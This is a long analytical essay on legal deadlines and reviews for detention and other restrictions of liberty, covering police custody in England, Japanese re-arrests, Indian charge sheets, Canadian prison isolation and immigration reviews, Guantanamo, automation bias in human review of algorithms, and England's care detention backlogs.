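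Most of the other findings are impressions. HMICFRS described reviewers in Cambridgeshire and London who left template text in the record, sometimes including contradictory passages they should have deleted. Such records contain no reasons specific to the person. In London, some reviewers decided to continue the detention before asking whether the detainee wanted to comment. In Cambridgeshire, some carried out reviews by telephone without speaking to the detainee, because custody staff were too busy to set up the call. The reports give no rates for these practices. Police Professional's *Suffolk custody handovers still unsafe despite HMICFRS warning* (August 2026) reported that "sleeping reviews" of people who were awake also took place in Suffolk, but gave no number.

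Suffolk had received a warning before. According to Police Professional's *Suffolk and Norfolk custody ‘positive though with some concerns’*, an earlier inspection had found breaches of the custody code, mostly concerning reviews, which called for "immediate remedial action". HMICFRS's *Police custody in Norfolk and Suffolk* dates that inspection to May 2018. Cordis Bright's evaluation may help explain why the problem lasted. Each force is inspected only about once every six or seven years, and HMICFRS cannot order a force to act on its recommendations.

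The inspections may also make reviews look better than they usually are. Since the pandemic, forces have had ten days' notice of a visit, and the random sample covers the week before the visit, so officers could have known about the inspection when they wrote those records. In Cambridgeshire, HMICFRS saw better reviews in person than it found on paper, which might mean that records understate good work or that people work more carefully when watched. In London, it also saw a lower share of sleeping reviews in the suites than it found in the records.

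Officials can do all this without bad intentions. In London one police inspector sometimes covers two custody suites with 70 to 80 cells between them, and has to choose whom to see in person because of the travel involved. Some newly promoted reviewers said they had received no formal training. In Cambridgeshire the reviewer might also be the duty manager for the whole force. Managers there checked a sample of records every month, but mainly for whether staff had completed each step, not how well. A reviewer with too little time can pass such a check by pasting in a template, which is a predictable response to the workload.

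The British Transport Police had a single suite with 20 cells, and its reviewers aimed to do reviews in person. HMICFRS saw them do so regularly and judged most reviews acceptable, although here too some reviewers had left template text unedited. Evidence from one small suite isn't conclusive, but it is consistent with the explanation that reviews suffer when the reviewer is far away or has too much else to do.

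### From unlimited bail to "released under investigation"

Police bail, which releases a suspect who must return to the station later, pauses the detention clock. Until 2017 the pause could last indefinitely. In 2011 a judge ruled that bail did not pause the clock, but the ruling stood only briefly.

The case concerned Paul Hookway, whom the Greater Manchester police first arrested on suspicion of murder in November 2010, according to the judgment by McCombe (2011). The police released him on bail after 27 hours and 57 minutes in custody. Five months later they wanted to question him again and asked magistrates to extend the old warrant. *PACE* by Day and Lorimer (2011) explained that the magistrates' court refused because the warrant had expired months earlier. Mr Justice McCombe agreed. He read the 96-hour limit as 96 consecutive hours from arrival at the station, whether or not the suspect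 spent them in a cell. *Stopping the clock*, by the law firm Burton Copeland, explained that the police therefore could not save unused hours for later.

For more than 25 years the police had counted only time in custody towards the limit. They often bailed suspects for months and sometimes for years, and about 80,000 people were on police bail when the ruling came. The government introduced an emergency bill on 5 July 2011, and it became law a week later. It confirmed that only time in custody counts, including in past cases. Day and Lorimer thought this retrospective effect might breach the human rights of people who could otherwise have sued for unlawful detention.

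Calling the old practice evasion would be unfair, because the police had followed an understanding of the law that nobody had successfully challenged. There are also good reasons to release a suspect while a laboratory examines the evidence, and the suspect is better off at home than in a cell. But the Act limited only the time in custody, not how long someone could remain a suspect with a duty to return, often under conditions such as staying away from a particular person or place.

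Parliament tried to close this gap with the Policing and Crime Act 2017. From April that year, the police had to release suspects without bail unless bail was necessary and proportionate. The Act set an initial bail limit of 28 days. A superintendent could extend this to three months, after which the police had to ask a magistrates' court for any further extension.

The new limit applied to bail, not to the investigation. Under the amended *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984*, the police could release a suspect with or without bail when the 24 hours were over, but the Act set no date by which anyone had to decide, or even review, the case of a suspect released without bail. The police called that status "released under investigation". Use of bail fell sharply, and large numbers of suspects were released under investigation instead. National figures on the change are still weak. As late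 as April 2026, the Home Office's data on released suspects covered only some of the 43 forces and was published as statistics still in development.

In 2020 the police and prosecution inspectorates reported jointly on the results. Suspects waited for long periods without news, and supervisors paid less attention to cases that had no bail date. Victims lost protection because the police cannot attach conditions to a release without bail. The inspectorates found that officers released suspects without bail even in cases of domestic abuse and other serious offences.

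The police had practical reasons for the change. Examining a phone or getting a decision from prosecutors could easily take longer than 28 days, and each extension of bail meant more paperwork for a senior officer. Parliament had also told them to prefer release without bail. Most of the change therefore looks like ordinary adaptation, even if some officers surely noticed that the new status had no deadline. Suspects were free of bail conditions but might wait indefinitely for a decision.

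The next reform, the Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022, removed the presumption against bail. The government called its bail provisions Kay's Law, after Kay Richardson, whose estranged husband murdered her in 2018 after the police had released him under investigation. A custody officer can now set bail for three months, an inspector can extend it to six and a superintendent to nine, before a court has to decide. Parliament made bail, the regulated status, easier to use in the hope that the police would return to it. It set no time limit on release under investigation, so the gap from 2017 remains, though officers have less reason to use it.

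A deadline that is too short for the work can therefore protect people less than a longer one, if the police can move them to a status without a deadline. A longer deadline only reduces the temptation to do so. To close this loophole, Parliament would have to start the clock on the day the police first treat someone as a suspect and keep it running whatever status they give that person.

### A new arrest and another 23 days

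Japanese police have 48 hours after an arrest to send a suspect to a prosecutor, who then has 24 hours to ask a judge for detention. The judge can allow ten days and then up to ten more. The authorities can therefore hold someone without bail for up to 23 days before they must charge or release them. But the limit applies to each alleged offence, so an arrest for a different offence starts a new period.

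The best-known example is the case of Carlos Ghosn, then chairman of the carmaker Nissan. Prosecutors in Tokyo arrested him on 19 November 2018 on suspicion of understating his pay over five financial years. On 10 December, when the time limit had almost run out, they charged him and arrested him again for allegedly doing the same over the next three years. On 20 December the Tokyo District Court refused to extend the second detention. The next day prosecutors arrested him a third time, on suspicion of breach of trust. He left detention on bail in March 2019, after 108 days. Ghosn denied all the charges and fled Japan before his trial.

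The second arrest is the clearest sign that the prosecutors were exploiting the clock. Both arrests concerned the same kind of conduct by the same person at the same company, which the prosecutors had divided by year. The breach of trust allegation is harder to judge because it concerned different facts and the prosecutors may have been preparing that case anyway. Its timing, however, meant that the court's refusal did not lead to the suspect's release.

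In 2020 the UN Working Group on Arbitrary Detention concluded that Ghosn's detention had been arbitrary and criticised the repeated arrests as an abuse of process. The Japanese government rejected this. It generally defends the system on the grounds that a judge independent of the investigators examines each arrest and each detention request. Prosecutors do need time to investigate an offence they discover late, but a judge who examines one arrest at a time is not deciding whether the person's total time in custody has become too long.

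Japanese courts have tried to limit the practice. They hold in principle that one offence justifies only one arrest and one period of detention. Some have also excluded confessions that police obtained by arresting someone for a minor offence to question them about a serious one. Prosecutors can still argue that each year of an alleged fraud is a separate offence.

The English *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984* has a stricter rule, under which the clock continues from the original arrest if officers arrest a suspect for a second offence while that person is already at the police station. Under that rule, the arrest of 10 December would not have given the police more time. The Act also bars the police from releasing someone at the deadline and arresting them again without a warrant for the same offence, unless new evidence has emerged. In 2017 Parliament widened this exception to include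 a new analysis of old evidence, if the police could not reasonably have done it earlier. That makes sense for a locked phone, but it also means that a suspect may have to argue about how quickly a laboratory could have worked.

### A charge sheet that is not finished

Indian law gives investigators 60 days to file a charge sheet against a suspect in custody, or 90 days for the most serious offences. The charge sheet is the police report that sets out the evidence and names the accused. If investigators miss the deadline, the suspect can claim release on bail. Once the charge sheet reaches the court, the suspect has to ask for bail in the ordinary way, and a judge may well refuse.

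The law also lets the police keep investigating after they file a charge sheet and send the court supplementary ones. Investigators who are running out of time can therefore file what they have, call the rest further investigation, and keep the suspect in custody.

Two judges of India's Supreme Court tried to end this in *Ritu Chhabaria v. Union of India* (2023). They held that the police could not defeat the right to bail by filing a charge sheet before they had finished investigating. The central government objected, and within weeks another bench of the court told lower courts not to rely on the ruling for the time being. In January 2024, two other judges of the court took a narrower view in a case about an alleged bank fraud at the housing lender DHFL. The investigators had filed within the 90 days but were still looking into other suspects and where some of the money had gone. The judges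 held that this did not matter because the charge sheet contained enough for a court to proceed against the men it named.

Investigators understandably want to file before the whole investigation is complete. A fraud with dozens of suspects may take years to untangle, the evidence against some of them will be ready long before the rest, and waiting for everything would help nobody. But the test of whether a court has enough to proceed is fairly easy to meet, and it concerns the charge sheet rather than whether the police still need the suspect in custody. Officers who file early to avoid the deadline can produce a charge sheet that looks the same as one from an honest investigation with more to do.

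A stricter test would be whether the trial of this suspect could start on what the police have filed. Police could still pursue other people, but they could not use a charge sheet filed mainly to stop the clock. The judges in the 2023 case went further and wanted a completed investigation, which may be why their ruling did not last.

### Rules that work without proof of motive

Intent is hard to prove in any of these cases. Ghosn's arrest the day after a judge refused more time is strong circumstantial evidence, but the evidence is weaker in most cases. Canadian prisons have moved people out of isolation shortly before an outside reviewer was due to rule, and US immigration authorities transfer detainees to distant states. Officials can usually give an administrative reason for such a move, and sometimes it is true.

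One way to distinguish evasion from adaptation is to ask what the officials knew and when. If they had grounds for the second arrest on the first day, they chose to delay it. Another way is to look at many cases together. Ordinary investigations should end at different points, so a large cluster of new arrests or thin charge sheets just before the deadline would suggest that officials were responding to the deadline rather than the evidence. The cluster would not show which individual cases were abuses.

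The most reliable rules in the English Act apply regardless of why officials acted as they did. A late review does not change the next deadline, whether the reviewer was lazy or dealing with an emergency. A second arrest at the station does not restart the clock, even if the officers acted in good faith.

Rules like these suit automated restrictions particularly well, because software can restart a clock without anyone intending it. Suppose the delivery app from the earlier example lifts the driver's suspension on Sunday, asks for another selfie on Monday and suspends the account again because it is still comparing the selfie with the same outdated photo. If each suspension starts a new 72-hour clock, the driver could be out of work for most of a month without the company missing a deadline. If the clock instead resumes where it stopped whenever the grounds are the same, the company has to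 have a person look at the photo.

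## What reviewers examine and whether repeated reviews free people

A review can happen on time and change nothing, for example if an employee only confirms that the software reported a mismatch and leaves the driver suspended. A time limit can make someone open the file, but the result depends on what that person examines, how willing they are to end the restriction, and whether anyone acts on the decision. Evidence from Canada's federal prisons is unusually detailed because outside researchers obtained the records of several hundred reviews.

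### Ninety-five days to an outside reviewer

Until 2019, Canadian prisons could separate people from other prisoners under "administrative segregation", which often amounted to solitary confinement. After appeal courts in British Columbia and Ontario ruled against it, Parliament replaced it with "structured intervention units". Prisons must offer people in these units four hours a day outside their cells, including two hours with other people, and under the law each stay should end as soon as possible.

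Several officials review each stay. In *Do Independent External Decision Makers Ensure that "An Inmate's Confinement … Is to End as Soon as Possible"?*, Sprott, Doob and Iftene (2021) pieced together the review timetable from an Act, regulations and the prison service's directives. They still found it hard to work out when an external decision maker must decide, although one of them is a law professor and they consulted prison lawyers.

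| Approximate day of the stay | Who decides whether it continues |
|---|---|
| 5 | The head of the prison |
| 35 | The head of the prison again |
| 65 | The senior deputy commissioner of the prison service |
| 95 | An independent external decision maker, whom the minister appoints |

If the external reviewer lets the stay continue, another external review follows about 60 days later. Everyone who decides before the first external review works for the prison service, so the first independent decision on the length of a stay comes after about three months. The Mandela Rules, the UN's minimum standards for the treatment of prisoners, prohibit solitary confinement for more than 15 days in a row. They define solitary confinement as 22 or more hours a day without meaningful human contact.

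The Act requires the external reviewer to consider the prisoner's correctional plan, whether the prison and the security classification are appropriate, and anything else that seems relevant. It sets no standard for how strong the case for isolation has to be. The prison service supplies the evidence in a standard package. Reviewers can order it to hand over more documents, but only ones they already know exist. Prisoners may respond in writing, which is difficult for many because the average literacy level in federal prisons is about grade 8. The reviewer may talk to the prisoner but does not have to.

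Almost nobody outside the system can read the decisions. Sprott and colleagues saw one decision, about 25 pages long, that someone had obtained through a freedom-of-information request. The government had blacked out nearly everything except the prisoner's name and age, the fact that he was Indigenous, and a footnote. In the footnote, the reviewer complained that a piece of information had passed from the prison to a regional manager and then to an assistant, who emailed it, and called this kind of hearsay unreliable. This reviewer at least questioned where the information came from, but one footnote cannot show whether others do.

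### What happened in 380 reviews

Sprott and colleagues analysed every referral for length of stay made during the first year of the new regime, before December 2020. The referrals came from 265 stays, and 380 of the reviews had an outcome.

| Outcome | Reviews | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The prisoner should stay in the unit | 224 | 59% |
| The prison service moved the prisoner out before the decision | 115 | 30% |
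| The prisoner should leave the unit | 33 | 9% |
| The reviewer found that there was nothing left to decide | 8 | 2% |

Reviewers decided 257 cases and kept the prisoner in the unit in 224 of them (87 percent). They did not remove prisoners with recorded mental health needs any faster than others. Black prisoners were more likely than others to go through two or more reviews, because they stayed longer.

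Among the twelve reviewers, the share of referrals that ended with a decision to stay ranged from 38 to 86 percent. This range somewhat exaggerates the differences between reviewers because the referrals include prisoners who left before a decision, and because a reviewer at the top of the range had few cases. But the reviewer at the bottom ordered 13 people out, about half of those whose cases reached a decision, while two colleagues with similar caseloads never ordered anyone out.

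Some reviewers may have been stricter with the prison service, or they may have received different kinds of cases or different information about them. The *2022 to 2023 Annual Report* (2024) of the Structured Intervention Units Implementation Advisory Panel, an official panel that monitored the units for the minister, makes the second explanation more plausible. It found that about 20 percent of referrals in Ontario ended in an order to leave, compared with about 3 percent in the Prairie provinces. A reviewer who worked mostly on Prairie cases could therefore look deferential because of regional differences. Nobody outside the system knows how it assigns cases.

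### Moved before the decision

The share of referrals in which the prisoner left before the reviewer could decide grew from 31 percent in 2020 to 43 percent in 2021 and 53 percent in 2022, according to the panel.

On a favourable reading, the deadline led officials to find people places outside isolation because they knew an outsider would soon ask why those people were still there. If so, the review had most of its effect before reviewers decided anything. In the first year, early moves outnumbered orders to leave isolation by more than three to one, and the uphold rate doesn't count any of these early moves.

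On an unfavourable reading, prisons moved prisoners to avoid the review. The panel describes a man it calls André, who spent 59 days in a unit, left on 28 February 2020 and returned to the same unit later that day for another 48 days. He spent 107 days there with a break of a few hours, but the records show two stays, each too short for an external review of its length. Of the people in the units on 23 March 2023, 30 percent had at some point gone back to a unit within four days of leaving one. Prisoners may also go to places the rules do not cover. Canada's prison ombudsman, the Correctional Investigator, found that one prison had kept people for weeks in what its staff called "hidden cells", partly because of pressure to keep the number of people in the unit low.

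Reviewers ordered prisoners out in 13 percent of their decisions in 2020, 15.5 percent in 2021 and 14 percent in 2022, a period when early moves became more common. If the prison service had been protecting its record by moving the prisoners whose cases it expected to lose, reviewers would have seen mostly cases where the service's position was strong, and the share of prisoners ordered out should have fallen. The fairly steady share is only weak evidence against selective moves, because the pandemic and much else also affected those years.

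Knowing where each person was a month after an early move would help show whether the deadline benefited them. Someone living on an ordinary wing probably benefited, or would have left anyway, while someone back in isolation did not. The panel recommended a regional review whenever a prisoner entered a different unit within five days of leaving one. The prison service promised to track these returns automatically. According to the panel's final report, *Solitary Confinement and the Structured Intervention Units in Canada's Penitentiaries* (2024), the service then marked the recommendation "Completed" without adding the tracking to its data system.

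Some early moves were probably useful and others were not, and the published figures don't show which were which. But André's case is reason enough not to count every early move as a release.

### Orders to leave that took months

Sprott and colleagues compared prisoners who had exactly one external review and then left the unit. Of the 26 whom the reviewer had ordered out, 7 were still there more than 60 days after the referral, compared with 2 of the 50 told to stay. Sprott and colleagues had expected prisoners to leave quickly after an order. The panel's final report found the same pattern in cases from January 2022 to June 2024, with 15 of 41 among those ordered out and 5 of 173 among those told to stay. The panel had earlier remarked that prisoners who wanted to get out soon were better off without an order to leave.

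That conclusion probably goes too far, because of how the researchers chose the cases. Prisoners who stay after a reviewer tells them to get a second external review about two months later, which removes them from the group with exactly one review. The comparison therefore leaves out most of the people who stayed longest after a decision against them, which makes the others in their group look quick to leave.

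The delays are real, however. If reviewers ordered a move within their 30-day limit, a prisoner still in the unit more than 60 days after the referral had waited at least a month since the order. The prison service's guidelines require immediate moves within the same prison but set no time limit for moves to another prison. A memo that the panel quotes counted the decisions nobody had yet carried out: 24 by external reviewers, 11 by the senior deputy commissioner and 44 by heads of prisons. The memo's author worried that the service's reputation could suffer if people thought it ignored the external reviewers.

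The same gap helps explain why some cases never reached an external reviewer. Sprott and colleagues found 105 stays of at least 76 days with no record of a referral, including 49 that lasted more than 120 days. The panel later counted 261 such cases among 821 long stays between 2020 and 2022. The only explanation the panel had was that external reviewers lose jurisdiction once a prison official decides that the prisoner should leave. The prisoner may then remain for weeks or months while the service arranges a transfer, and no outsider reviews the delay.

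The same thing would happen to the driver if an employee marked the appeal as successful but the account stayed locked because another team had to reset it. A company that measures only the time until a decision would count this as a fast review, so it should measure the time until the driver can work again.

### Long stays after five years

The panel's final report covers 537 external decisions since 2022. Reviewers kept the prisoner in the unit in 89 percent of them, slightly more than in the first year. Reviewers still differed widely. One had decided 62 cases without ordering anyone out, while two others had ordered prisoners out in 38 percent of their 72 cases.

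A better test of the whole regime is whether long isolation became rarer.

| Period | Regime | Stays of 61 days or more per 1,000 prisoners |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–18 | Administrative segregation | 33.2 |
| 2018–19 | Administrative segregation | 39.1 |
| 2020 | Structured intervention units | 34.1 |
| 2021 | Structured intervention units | 31.6 |
| 2022 | Structured intervention units | 25.7 |
| 2023 | Structured intervention units | 33.7 |
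| 2024 (estimate from the first half) | Structured intervention units | 38.0 |

Long stays were about as common in 2023 and 2024 as before Parliament added external reviewers. The newer figures may be too low, because the prison service counts a stay like André's as two. But Sprott and colleagues acknowledged that long stays might have been more common without the reviewers, which a comparison over time cannot rule out.

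Local practice seems to matter more than external review. Of the stays that began in 2022, 22 percent lasted more than a month in Quebec, compared with 66 percent in the Pacific region. External reviewers had little to do with that difference, because they normally receive a case only after about 60 days. On one day in March 2024, the panel found a man who had spent 594 consecutive days in a unit. On the normal schedule, he should have had about nine external reviews by then.

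The panel's mandate ended in December 2024. The minister said that independent oversight would continue through the external reviewers and the Correctional Investigator, according to Public Safety Canada's *Minister McGuinty welcomes final Structured Intervention Unit Implementation Advisory Panel report* (2025). Mehler Paperny (2026) reports in *Hidden solitary* that the use of isolation in Canadian prisons has been growing.

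### A hearing every 30 days

The obvious remedy is to bring in the independent reviewer sooner and more often, as Canada already does for people in immigration detention. A member of the Immigration Division, a tribunal separate from the border agency, must review the detention after 48 hours, again within the next seven days, and then at least once every 30 days. The detainee attends a hearing and can have a lawyer. The member considers whether the person is likely to disappear, is a danger to the public or has not established their identity. The member also considers how long the detention has lasted and whether there are alternatives.

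On paper, Canada's 30-day immigration detention reviews are among the better recurring reviews anywhere, but some people have remained in detention for years. Kashif Ali spent more than seven years in custody because Canada wanted to deport him and no country would accept him as its citizen. At one hearing every 30 days, that is about 85 reviews. He was released in April 2017 after an Ontario judge heard his habeas corpus application and found that the detention had become unlawful. The judge considered whether Canada could keep holding a man it had no realistic prospect of deporting, and had no new facts about Ali's nationality.

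The tribunal then commissioned an external audit of long detentions, which it published in 2018. The auditor, Katherine Laird, found that members often relied on earlier decisions instead of examining the case afresh. They tended to accept the border agency's account without testing it, and mistakes could pass from one hearing to the next. Many detainees had no lawyer to point them out. The tribunal revised its guidelines in 2019 and told members to assess each case anew.

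The members were not necessarily careless. In 2004 the Federal Court of Appeal had held that a member who departed from an earlier decision to detain someone had to give clear and compelling reasons. This rule makes sense if it stops members from reversing each other on a whim, but it also makes release more work than continued detention. The imbalance grows with each review, because a member at the fortieth hearing has to explain why 39 earlier decisions no longer hold. Short intervals between reviews can make this worse. Little is likely to change in 30 days, so a reviewer who asks only what is new will usually find nothing, even if the original reason for detention was weak.

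### Guantanamo's periodic reviews

In March 2011, President Obama ordered periodic reviews for prisoners held without trial at the US naval base at Guantanamo Bay. A board of officials from six departments and agencies had to decide whether detention was still necessary to protect against a "continuing significant threat" to the United States. The board did not rule on whether the detention was lawful. Each prisoner had a military officer to help him and could bring a private lawyer.

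| Step | What the order promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First reviews | Within a year, by March 2012 | First hearing in November 2013, last in September 2016 |
| Later full reviews | Every three years | Began for some prisoners in 2016 |
| Reviews of the file in between | Every six months | Some led to an early full review |

Once the hearings started, they did much more to free people than Canada's external reviews did. By the time Obama left office in January 2017, the board had considered 64 men and approved 38 of them for transfer to another country, and most of those 38 had left. For these men, the main fault was the delay, which for some exceeded four years.

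Under President Trump, between 2017 and January 2021, the board approved one man, although the order, the standard and most of the prisoners were the same as before. Many prisoners stopped attending because they saw no point, which gave the board less reason to change its mind, and the men who remained may have been harder cases. But within about a year of President Biden taking office, the board approved more than a dozen of them, including Saifullah Paracha, a 73-year-old Pakistani businessman whom earlier boards had repeatedly refused. He is unlikely to have become less dangerous just as the presidency changed. The most likely explanation is that officials on the board were responding to what their superiors wanted, which is the risk when reviewers are not independent.

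Approval didn't guarantee release either. In July 2016, the board approved the release of Abdul Latif Nasser, a Moroccan. The paperwork was not ready before Obama left office, and Nasser did not go home until July 2021.

### How to read an uphold rate

Canada's external reviewers upheld 89 percent of the stays they decided. The hearing officer in Orange County upheld nearly the same share, rejecting one arrest in eleven based on the police papers. In English care detention, the approval rate is 97.5 percent. These rates don't show whether the reviewers make good decisions.

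A high uphold rate can mean that the reviewer was careful and nearly all the original decisions were correct. It can also mean that the reviewer signs everything, or that the prison releases the people it has the weakest case for holding before the review. A low rate is also ambiguous, since it may reflect a thorough reviewer or very poor original decisions.

The number of wrongful restrictions a reviewer misses is still unknown, but one way to estimate it is to mix test cases with known answers into the ordinary work. Airports test X-ray screeners this way by adding images of fake weapons to scans of real bags. Suppose two teams at a delivery company each review 1,000 suspensions and lift 100 of them. The company also gives each team 100 test cases in which the suspension was definitely wrong and 100 in which it was definitely right.

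| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Uphold rate in real cases | 90% | 90% |
| Wrongful test suspensions that the team lifts | 90 of 100 | 25 of 100 |
| Justified test suspensions that the team lifts | 2 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| Estimated wrongful suspensions among the 1,000 real ones | 91 | 348 |
| Wrongful suspensions that stay in place | 9 | 261 |

The company can estimate *w*, the share of real suspensions that are wrongful, from the share of all suspensions that the team lifts. That overall share equals *wc* + (1 − *w*)*f*, where *c* is the share of wrongful suspensions the team catches and *f* is the share of justified ones it lifts by mistake. The company knows the overall share and can measure *c* and *f* with the test cases, so it can solve for *w*. For Team B, *w* is (0.10 − 0.02) ÷ (0.25 − 0.02), or about 35 percent.

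The test cases have to resemble real ones, and reviewers must not be able to recognise them. Old cases work well if the truth later came out, for example when a driver proved their identity in person. Test cases may also improve the reviewers' work a little. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports that people looking for objects in cluttered pictures missed 7 percent of them when half the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only one in a hundred did. Reviewers who almost never see a wrongful suspension may likewise stop expecting one. For the same reason, a company that uses many test cases may overestimate how well its reviewers do the rest of the time.

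Some decisions to restrict liberty have no known right answer. Whether a prisoner is too dangerous for an ordinary wing, for example, is a judgement that nobody can check against the truth afterwards. A second reviewer can still decide a sample of cases without knowing what the first one decided, but a high rate of agreement doesn't by itself show that their decisions are sound. If both uphold 90 percent of cases at random, they will agree 82 percent of the time by chance (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1), and if both uphold every case, they will always agree. The disagreements are more useful, because someone can go through them and find out what one reviewer saw and the other missed.

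Comparing reviewers is the cheapest way to gather evidence, since most organisations already have the data, but the comparison is informative only if cases are assigned at random. In Canada's latest figures, most external reviewers, taken together, ordered people out in 8 percent of cases. If every case had that same 8 percent chance, the probability of a given reviewer making no such orders in 62 cases would be less than 1 in 100. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain such a result, but the region or type of case might. Random assignment would settle this at almost no cost, although it would be limited where reviewers work in only one region or language.

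Based on the table above, I would lean towards test cases for account suspensions and blind second reviews for imprisonment if I could choose only one check for each.

### When the first decision came from a machine

Many governments rely on human review to make automated decisions acceptable. Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for such review in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which he first circulated in 2021. Some prohibited decisions without human involvement, some required that officials be free to overrule the system, and some required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argued that all of them assumed people could oversee algorithms, while most research at the time suggested that people could not do so reliably. He also worried that a nominal reviewer lets an agency adopt a bad system and blame the reviewer for the system's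 errors. He wanted agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they use it.

In *Automation Bias in AI-assisted Medical Decision-making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach and colleagues (2025) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with advice from an AI system. The advice improved their results overall, but in 7 percent of cases wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct judgement. Time pressure did not make such reversals more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of time pressure.

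Errors in automated advice can still mislead reviewers who have been trained to use AI. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, and asked them to make diagnoses with advice from a chatbot. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. That group scored 73 percent on average, compared with 85 percent for the doctors who got correct advice. The loss on the three affected cases was presumably larger than this difference, because the averages also include three cases without planted errors.

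The work each answer requires may matter as much as the total workload. Beck and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check an AI system's suggestions in a labelling task. Some participants only had to flag mistakes, while others also had to correct them. Those who had to correct mistakes put in less effort and accepted more wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it. Canadian immigration members face a similar burden to the participants who had to make corrections, because they have to write compelling reasons only if they release someone. A company creates the same problem if its employees can uphold a suspension with one click but have to fill in a form and ask a supervisor before lifting it.

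Reviewers may also fail to correct a system's bias. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, tested about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy who made hiring or lending decisions with help from an AI system. They followed a discriminatory system's advice about as often as a fair one's. A reviewer who sees one case at a time is unlikely to notice that a system treats one group worse. The pattern appears only across many cases, so someone has to look for it in the combined data.

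In all of these experiments, people received advice while making a decision. A reviewer of an automated restriction faces a decision that is already in force, and may be held responsible if a dangerous driver goes back to work. That probably makes deference more likely, but these studies did not measure it. The pathologists did better with the system than without it, and most of them kept most of their correct answers when it was wrong, so the studies do not support the conclusion that human review is worthless.

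The order of the review steps is easier to change than the reviewer's attitude. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge whether defendants were guilty, with advice from a supposed AI system that was sometimes wrong. Wrong advice made participants' judgements less accurate when they saw it before making their own judgement than when they saw it afterwards. The delivery company could apply this to its selfie checks at little cost. The employee would see the two photos without the software's verdict, record whether they show the same person, and only then see what the software decided. Lifting the suspension should also take no more clicks than upholding it.

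## How often deadlines are met, and why backlogs form

In England, councils have 21 days to review the confinement of people in care homes and hospitals who cannot consent to it, and they finish only about one in five of these reviews on time. Every council has to report its figures, so researchers can use them to work out what causes the delays.

### England's 21 days

The Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards cover adults who lack the mental capacity to agree to where they live and how others care for them, for example because of dementia or a severe learning disability. Parliament introduced them after a psychiatric hospital kept HL, a man with autism, because its staff thought this was best for him, although his carers wanted him at home. The European Court of Human Rights found that the hospital had deprived him of his liberty in breach of the European Convention on Human Rights. The safeguards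 took effect in 2009.

The care home or hospital must ask the local council to authorise the confinement. The council then appoints at least two people, including a doctor, to carry out six assessments. They check that the person is an adult, has a mental disorder and lacks the capacity to decide. They also check whether an earlier refusal by the person, or an objection from someone with legal power to decide for them, prevents the confinement, and whether mental health law should apply instead. Finally, they check that the confinement is in the person's best interests, necessary to prevent harm and proportionate. If all six requirements are met, the council can authorise the confinement for up to a year.

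The 21-day limit applies to standard applications. In an emergency, the home or hospital can authorise the confinement itself for seven days, and the council must finish its assessments within that time.

According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards, England, 2024 to 2025*, councils received 364,900 applications in the year to March 2025 and completed 353,935. Of the 149,755 standard applications they completed, councils finished 21.1 percent within 21 days. Completed applications, both standard and urgent, took an average of 126 days.

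The 21.1 percent therefore describes well under half of the completed cases. The other 204,000 or so were urgent, with a deadline of seven days, a third as long. Nobody can calculate how often councils met it because, according to the Department of Health and Social Care, the national data do not include the date the clock starts, which is when the home or hospital grants itself the authorisation. *The state of health care and adult social care in England 2023/24*, from the care regulator CQC, notes that an urgent authorisation can be extended by another seven days. Even 14 days is a small fraction of the average wait. Wales has the same safeguards, and Care Inspectorate Wales' *Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards* monitoring report for 2024–25 found that many urgent authorisations there run out before the assessments are done.

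An application counts as completed in these statistics once the council closes the file, even if the review required by law never took place. Half of the completed applications (178,140) ended without any assessment. Most of the people concerned had probably left the hospital or home, or died, before an assessor reached them.

Councils granted 97.5 percent of the applications they fully assessed. For the year before, NHS England recorded 4,315 refusals, of which 51 percent were due to a change in circumstances and 25 percent to the person's death. Only 21 percent were refused because the person didn't meet the criteria, which is about 900 of the nearly 146,000 people whom councils had fully assessed. Very few people therefore leave confinement because an assessor said they should, but those whose confinement the council authorises also get a representative and a way to challenge it in court.

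### Why the average wait is four months

A formula from the study of queues, Little's law, links the wait to the size of the backlog:

average wait = average backlog ÷ cases completed per day

If 1,000 people are in a backlog, together they accumulate 1,000 days of waiting every day. If ten cases leave the backlog each day and its size stays the same, those ten must have waited an average of 100 days each.

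English councils had 123,790 unfinished applications at the end of March 2024 and 118,850 a year later, an average of 121,320. They completed 353,935 applications during that year, or about 970 a day. Dividing the average backlog by the daily completion rate gives 125 days, and councils reported an average wait of 126 days.

The match is a little lucky. Councils received 10,965 more applications than they completed that year, so the backlog should have grown to about 134,800, but they reported that it shrank. Based on what councils have said in earlier years, the department explains this mainly by old backlog figures being too high, because they included duplicates and applications that should have been closed. If the backlog had grown to 134,800, the formula would give 133 days. The formula also works tolerably for the previous year, when it gives a wait of about 140 days from the backlog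 at the end of March and councils reported 144.

Councils receive roughly 1,000 applications a day, so to bring the average wait down to 21 days they could have only about 21,000 open at any time. They have more than five times as many. Even if they cut the number to 21,000, many people would normally still wait longer than the deadline, because 21 days would only be the average.

The formula holds whatever order councils take the cases in, as long as the order doesn't change how much work they get through. The share of cases decided on time can therefore change while the average wait stays the same. For example, a council might complete ten applications a day and have a steady backlog of 1,200. If it takes them strictly in order, everyone waits 120 days and nobody's review is on time. If it picks out two urgent-looking cases each day and deals with them at once, two of the ten (20 percent)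 are on time and the other eight wait 150 days, so the average is still 120 days.

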